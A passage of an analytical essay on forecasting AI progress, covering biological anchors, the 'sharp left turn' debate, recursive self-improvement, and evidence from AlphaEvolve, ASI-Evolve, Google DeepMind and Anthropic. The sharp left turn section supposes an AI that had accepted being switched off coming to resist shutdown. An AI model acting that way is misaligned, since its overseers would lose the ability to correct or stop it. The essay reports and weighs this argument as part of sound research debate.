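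The error matters even to someone who fully accepts the evolution anchor. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, 18 orders of magnitude fewer than the anchor's 10⁴¹. Effective compute would close that gap in about 32 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year, but in less than 18 if it grew 10.7-fold. The faster rate moves the date from the early 2050s to the late 2030s, even with the same estimate for evolution.

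Alexander defends the general approach. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them and keeping an estimate based on one human brain barely changes the forecast. When Crox put the new growth rates into a later model of the same kind, its forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that a method deserves no credit for errors that happen to cancel. More than 90% of the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, whose brain activity had little to do with how humans evolved. If the method can produce such a number, its other numbers deserve suspicion too. This criticism is strongest against including the anchor in an average, where counting the nematodes shifts the forecast. In an upper bound, counting them only makes the bound looser.

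Yudkowsky had objected to biological forecasts on similar grounds. According to Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* (2022), Yudkowsky thought training an AI was best compared to something between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and a human childhood, in which an intelligent brain learns as much as it can from limited data. By Cotra's figures, that range runs from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations, which is too wide to give a useful date.

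Newer forecasts still have to extrapolate, but they can do so from measurements of AI itself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures, describes a model that estimates how much effective compute is needed to automate coding. The model starts from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research organization METR.

### The sharp left turn

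The forecast of a sudden leap concerns the shape of progress more than its cost. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, calls the leap a "sharp left turn". The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Natural selection shaped the brains of apes for survival and reproduction. It never tested them on rocket engineering.
2. Abilities that helped, such as forming accurate beliefs, turned out to work in almost any field. Humans soon built machines that flew faster and higher than any bird.
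3. Many kinds of AI training also reward accurate thinking. At some point, an AI may therefore become good at fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training for its most impressive feats.
4. Its goals may not carry over in the same way. Selection gave people a desire for sex because sex led to offspring, but people who understand this still use contraception. Similarly, an AI that had learned to accept being switched off might start to resist once it could reason about the consequences.

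According to Soares, an AI might leap ahead by becoming general enough, even if it does not rewrite itself. Humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

The first three steps predict the leap in abilities, and the last explains why Soares considers it dangerous. Soares calls human evolution the one real example of intelligence being developed. But one example is weak evidence about how intelligence usually develops, unless the cause of the human leap is also present in AI development.

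### Culture as a one-time gain

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the rapid rise in human capabilities is not evidence that AI will make a similar jump. In most animals, what an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes accumulate. Human culture let each generation pass on part of what it had learned, so the results of the brain's already fast learning began to accumulate too.

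Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second would make about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Human abilities could therefore rise sharply without any sudden improvement in the brain.

AI developers discard far less learning than evolution did. Evolution spent billions of steps on the inner loop of meta-learning for each step of the outer loop, then discarded most of the results. Developers put most of their computation into training one large model and keep what it learns. They train each new model largely from scratch, but Pope points out that each also uses far more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all earlier models together would have used only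 11% as much as the newest. Reusing all of that work would therefore be a modest gain, much smaller than the one culture gave humans.

Pope concludes that evolution should play no part in forecasting how fast AI will improve. He gives the example of a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from this about their own cars. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that this standard would rule out nearly every historical comparison, because the causes are never exactly the same. Pope replies in the comments on that essay that the landmine example shows how two cases can look alike and have entirely different causes.

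Pope is right that a known cause should count for more than a surface resemblance. But the conclusion depends on having found the whole cause of the human leap, which is less certain. Many animals also pass on information outside their genes. Young animals imitate their parents, for example, and beavers inherit dams. If passing on information this way were enough, other species might have made a similar leap.

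Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, suggests that scientific progress requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Byrnes argues that Pope explains only the sharing. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense and discard it if it doesn't. An AI that could do the same in every field might go far beyond existing human knowledge, even though earlier models had already absorbed that knowledge.

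When Byrnes wrote this in January 2025, public models had little of this ability, and AI had not proved any long-standing conjecture on its own. That has changed in mathematics, where OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026. It is harder to tell how far AI can go in fields such as law or military strategy, where no program can check the answer.

Byrnes also notes that what a model works out during a task is usually lost unless developers use it in later training. This resembles the bottleneck Pope describes in animals, because many copies of a model may solve similar problems without learning from one another. A method that let them accumulate this experience safely and cheaply could bring a gain that Pope's comparison of training runs leaves out. The size of that gain would depend on how much useful experience is being lost, which cannot be estimated from the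 history of apes.

### Who designs the learning algorithm

Byrnes nevertheless rejects evolution as a model of AI development in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), which distinguishes two algorithms in a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The inner algorithm takes the screen as input and chooses moves. The outer algorithm, which people wrote, changes the inner one so that it plays better. When the brain evolved, natural selection was the outer algorithm, and the inner one was a brain that could itself learn about the world.

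Human-level AI would follow the same pattern if an automated search found a general learning algorithm that its developers did not design or understand. Byrnes considers this unlikely to be the main route, because people can write the learning algorithm themselves, and training can then build up knowledge of the world directly. If the algorithm they write can already do that, there is little reason to make it discover a second one that does the same job. Searching for one also takes a lot of computation, because each candidate has to learn for a while before anyone can tell how good it is. If one such test took 10²⁶ operations, testing a million candidates would take 10³².

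Byrnes accepts that automated searches may help with parts of the design, as the search that produced Lion did. The distinction between the two routes is also less clear than it was in 2021. People designed the training methods for language models, but the models learned to pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters. So training can produce a learner inside the system that people wrote, and it has done this with far less computation than evolution used.

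If Byrnes is right about the main route, engineers can mostly skip the search that would take 10⁴¹ operations. AI abilities could still leap for other reasons, and Pope describes two. AI could contribute more to AI research than people do, or it could collect its own training data much faster than human scientists can. Pope expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap, and researchers can already study early forms of both in existing systems.

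## Whether evolving code speeds up AI development

If AI does more of AI research, each new model could help build the next one sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965, as Salvaggio recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. AI researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, though some use the term for any AI that helps build its successor and others only for AI that does so without people.

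AlphaEvolve fits the broader meaning, because it sped up the training of Gemini, the model that proposes its edits. But one such gain doesn't start an explosion, which requires each gain to lead to a larger one. In a September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen and colleagues point out that repeated optimization is not recursive by itself. They find that in limited settings, some systems have improved how they produce later changes, but that nobody has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

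### A simple model of feedback

Suppose that one round of research with AI makes research faster by g, measured as a share of its original speed. The faster research produces a gain r times as large in the next round, and so on. If r is below 1, the gains add up to a finite total:

g + gr + gr² + … = g/(1 − r)

With a first gain of 1% and r = 0.5, the gains are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total approaches 2%. At r = 1, every round adds another 1%. At r = 1.1, the gains grow by a tenth each time, which makes little difference at first and an enormous one later:

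| Rounds | Total gain if r = 0.5 | If r = 1 | If r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 10% | 16% |
| 25 | 2% | 25% | 98% |
| 50 | 2% | 50% | 1,164% |

A loop with r below 1 can still speed up progress, because it amplifies gains that come from outside it, such as when people have new ideas or companies buy more computers. If these outside gains add 1% every round and r is 0.5, each 1% eventually grows to 2% through the loop. Progress then settles at 2% a round, twice the pace without the loop. AI could therefore double a lab's pace without causing an explosion.

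The model keeps r constant, although r could rise when AI models can do new kinds of research and fall when the easy improvements run out. It also measures time in rounds instead of months. If doubling the speed of research halves the time each round takes, steady growth per round becomes exponential growth over time.

### What weakens the feedback

When one part of research speeds up, the other parts limit the overall pace. If programming takes half of a project's time, making it instant would only double the project's speed.

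Experiments need computers, and a better model does not immediately produce more computers. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reports a January interview in which Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said a shortage of memory chips was slowing the industry. AI companies must also divide their computers between training new models and running existing ones for customers. Hassabis added that companies now keep more of their research private, so ideas spread less easily between them.

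Evaluation can also be slow. Scoring a circle-packing program takes minutes, but testing a new way to train language models requires training one, and the result may be partly luck. Buntz (2025) reports in *Google on how AI will extend researchers* that the Google scientist Annalisa Pawlosky sees the constraint in science shifting from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. A lab that can test 100 ideas a month benefits from a model that proposes 10,000 ideas instead of 1,000 only if the model can also pick out the promising ones.

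Improvements also become harder to find, as they did for the *E. coli* populations. Software engineers see something similar when they repeatedly speed up the same routine, because each speedup leaves less running time to remove.

### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

The clearest case of code evolution helping to train the model it relies on is a routine for multiplying large matrices. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide this calculation into blocks. This made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine had taken up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 4% more.

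A 1% saving on a very expensive training run is worth a lot of money, but it is small next to the usual pace of progress. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. That is roughly 0.5% a day, so AlphaEvolve's saving was worth about two days of ordinary progress. (The comparison only gives a sense of scale, because a faster routine saves time without reducing the number of operations.)

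AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips and sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used routine in language models, by up to 32.5%. Optimizing such routines took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

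A year later, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. But the account gives no new figure for Gemini's training. It also covers only successes, without how many searches failed or what they cost, so it cannot be used to work out AlphaEvolve's average return.

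These savings probably do little to improve AlphaEvolve itself. A Gemini model that costs 1% less to train still proposes the same edits. To improve those edits, Google would have to spend the savings on making the next model better at writing code, and a 1% larger budget would make very little difference. The time saved for engineers may matter more, because they can work on something else instead of spending weeks on a routine.

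### ASI-Evolve

Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, aimed code evolution at more central parts of AI development. Their system adds two things to a loop like AlphaEvolve's. It looks up related knowledge before writing each program, and afterwards another component reads the full experimental record and writes a short analysis for later rounds. They applied the system to three problems:

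| What the system designed | Test | Baseline | Best evolved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attention layer, the part of a language model that relates words to each other | Average accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters | 51.04% | 52.01% |
| Rules for cleaning training text | Average accuracy of models with 3 billion parameters on 18 benchmarks | 40.17% | 44.13% |
| A reinforcement learning algorithm | A 14-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems | 45.92% | 50.96% |

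The attention layers had to handle long texts without the amount of computation growing with the square of the length. The baseline was DeltaNet, a human design. In 1,773 rounds, the system found 105 designs that beat DeltaNet in tests on medium-sized models. Xu and colleagues then trained five of them at the larger size. The best one beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, while Mamba2, another human design, beat it by 0.34.

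The figures compare the sizes of two gains and don't measure speed, but New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* took them to mean that the system was nearly three times faster at improving itself. ASI-Evolve didn't improve itself either, because the new layers went into small test models, not into the language model that proposed the designs.

The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search, but by only 0.25 points on six others. Xu and colleagues say their system does not optimize its code for the hardware, so its designs may run more slowly than the best human ones.

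The system wrote separate rules for cleaning each category of document in the training text. Training a model to test each set of rules would have been much slower, so a language model graded 50 cleaned documents at a time instead. Models trained on the cleaned text still performed better, but four multiple-choice benchmarks account for 88% of the improvement. The baseline model did little better than guessing on all four, so part of the gain may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions at all.

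In the reinforcement learning experiment, 10 algorithms from 300 rounds beat the baseline on a small model, and three of them kept a statistically significant advantage on a larger one. The best raised the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 20% to 31.67%, a gain of about three and a half questions out of 30.

People supplied much of the system's knowledge. For the attention layers, it started with DeltaNet and about 150 notes from 100 research papers. For reinforcement learning, it started with 10 papers that Xu and colleagues had selected. They classified 51.7% of all attention designs as coming from the notes, 38.2% as coming from the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% as new. Among the 105 successful designs, 44.8% came from earlier experiments and 6.6% were new. New Atlas reports that Xu told the Chinese outlet 36Kr, "We don't pursue 'blind evolution' without human guidance."

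When the researchers withheld such notes on the problem of packing circles into a square, the system started slowly but kept improving. This suggests that human knowledge mostly saved time, at least on a problem where solutions can be tested quickly. If each test takes hours of training, a slow start may use up the budget before the system finds an improvement.

### Reports from Google and Anthropic

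AI companies have begun to measure whether their research as a whole is getting faster. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration from start to finish, although AI was automating some parts of the work. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives some of the numbers behind this. AI wrote more than 75% of the production code. The share of code changes that engineers handed over to AI completely rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, so about 88% still needed people.

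Google DeepMind also tracks progress with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 a month afterwards, which is 30% faster. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could be a real acceleration or chance. The model Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

In November, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities, as Mathur reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升* (2026) notes that the interview included no estimate of how large this effect was.

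The two statements can both be true, because AI can help with most tasks without speeding up the whole process enough to show in an index. Google had also released another model, Neon, between the report and the interview. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the company was "pretty far from the end state of RSI" (recursive self-improvement), according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He described agents working alongside researchers, which is self-improvement only in the broader sense. Still, an interview without numbers is much weaker evidence than the report.

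The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes how METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's internal data. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI on easily measured tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The low end matches the 30% in Google DeepMind's index, so the two companies may differ less than their conclusions suggest.

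METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause of the speed-up. New staff, data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned the investigation and was about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't check the estimate, though this is no reason to think it is wrong.

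Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. If METR is right, most of that increase did not lead to faster progress, as one would expect when programming is only part of the work.

### How much of the progress comes from evolutionary search

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Outside estimates of how much computation went into Claude models have typically been too high. But "algorithmic progress" covers every better method, whether a person, a coding agent or an evolutionary search found it. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible, because a company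 may need to run many experiments to find a method that greatly reduces the computation needed for the final training run.

The available figures for each source of progress measure different things:

| Source | Best available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 1% less training time for Gemini and 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | The total effect of all searches, including failures |
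| AI-written code and AI-run experiments | METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up | Most of the reasoning behind the estimate |
| Human research | People contributed to about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind | How much progress those people would have made without AI |
| Computing power | Google DeepMind's explanation for Argon's high score | How much of it went into experiments |

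The rows also overlap, since AlphaEvolve's programs are AI-written code, but a rough estimate of evolutionary search's contribution is still possible. The published results for Gemini's training amount to one 1% saving. If evolutionary search produced twenty such savings every year, together they would multiply efficiency by 1.22. Sixfold growth requires multiplying by 1.22 about nine times, so the savings would account for roughly a ninth of the progress.

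No public evidence suggests that evolutionary search caused most of the recent speed-up. A coding agent that fixes a bug or runs an experiment for a researcher contributes to progress without evolving a population of programs. Evolutionary search could matter more in future, or in work that companies have not published.

### Whether the data reveal r

METR's estimate gives a value for r under one large assumption, that the feedback has already settled at a steady pace. In that case, r equals the share of current progress that comes from the loop. With last year's pace set to 1, this year's is 2. AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.8 out of a total of 2, so r is 0.4. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, r runs from about 0.2 to 0.5. AI was surely already contributing a year ago, which would make these values somewhat higher. Values like these would mean faster progress but no explosion.

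The assumption may be false, though. Suppose that people and new computers add 1% in each round and that the loop adds r times the previous round's gain:

| Round | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 1.50% | 2.10% |
| 3 | 1.75% | 3.31% |
| 4 | 1.88% | 4.64% |
| 5 | 1.94% | 6.11% |

The pace has roughly doubled by the second round if r is 1.1, and by the fifth if r is 0.5. The doubling alone doesn't show which is happening, but later rounds would, because the pace keeps rising if r is 1.1 and levels off if r is 0.5. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's scores began to climb about twice as steeply around October 2025. A single change to a steeper line looks more like a pace that has levelled off, but this evidence covers only one year, and a straight line on one benchmark scale can be a curve on another.

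The normal pace of progress is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows sixfold a year, while the data in Crox's review imply that it triples. Efficiency doubles about 1.6 times as often at the sixfold rate as at the threefold rate, so the two estimates differ by more than the 30% acceleration in Google DeepMind's index.

Researchers could measure r more directly by giving two successive models the same number of chips and the same time to improve a training method. If the older model makes training 10% cheaper and the newer one, starting from that result, makes it another 6% cheaper, r is about 0.6 for that task. The newer model has to start from the older one's result so that the test accounts for improvements getting harder to find. To be convincing, the experiment would need several generations of models, many repetitions and tasks that matter for AI progress as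 a whole. No published study has done all of this.

### Whether "evolution" predicts anything more

Economists have a standard way to model research without mentioning evolution. Let A be the efficiency of AI and E the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for computers. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If AI does all the research and its effort grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 13%. If β is 0.3 instead, each doubling raises it by about 15%.

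Neither λ nor β depends on whether programs have offspring, so calling a system evolution does not determine their values. A model that keeps editing a single program and a system that breeds a thousand programs have the same forecast if their λ and β are the same.

Evolutionary theory is more useful for designing the search. It gives reasons to keep weaker candidates in an archive, which made a large difference to the Darwin Gödel Machine, and to choose parents carefully. When Xu and colleagues tested ways of choosing parents on the circle problem, random choice worked well at first but later fell behind two methods that took scores or variety into account. In single runs with the same language model, a method that favored high scores but still gave neglected programs a chance matched the best known result in 17 rounds, while one that deliberately preserved different kinds of program took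 79. Xu and colleagues suggest that variety mattered less because the notes from research papers already guided the search well. Such choices can make research effort more productive, but researchers still have to measure by how much.

Evolvability is the biological concept closest to r. A fitter *E. coli* cell is not generally better at producing the next useful mutation, so the bacteria's slowing progress is a poor guide to systems in which a better model also proposes better changes. Zhang and colleagues looked for this feedback in Hyperagents, but their tests did not establish a lasting advantage.
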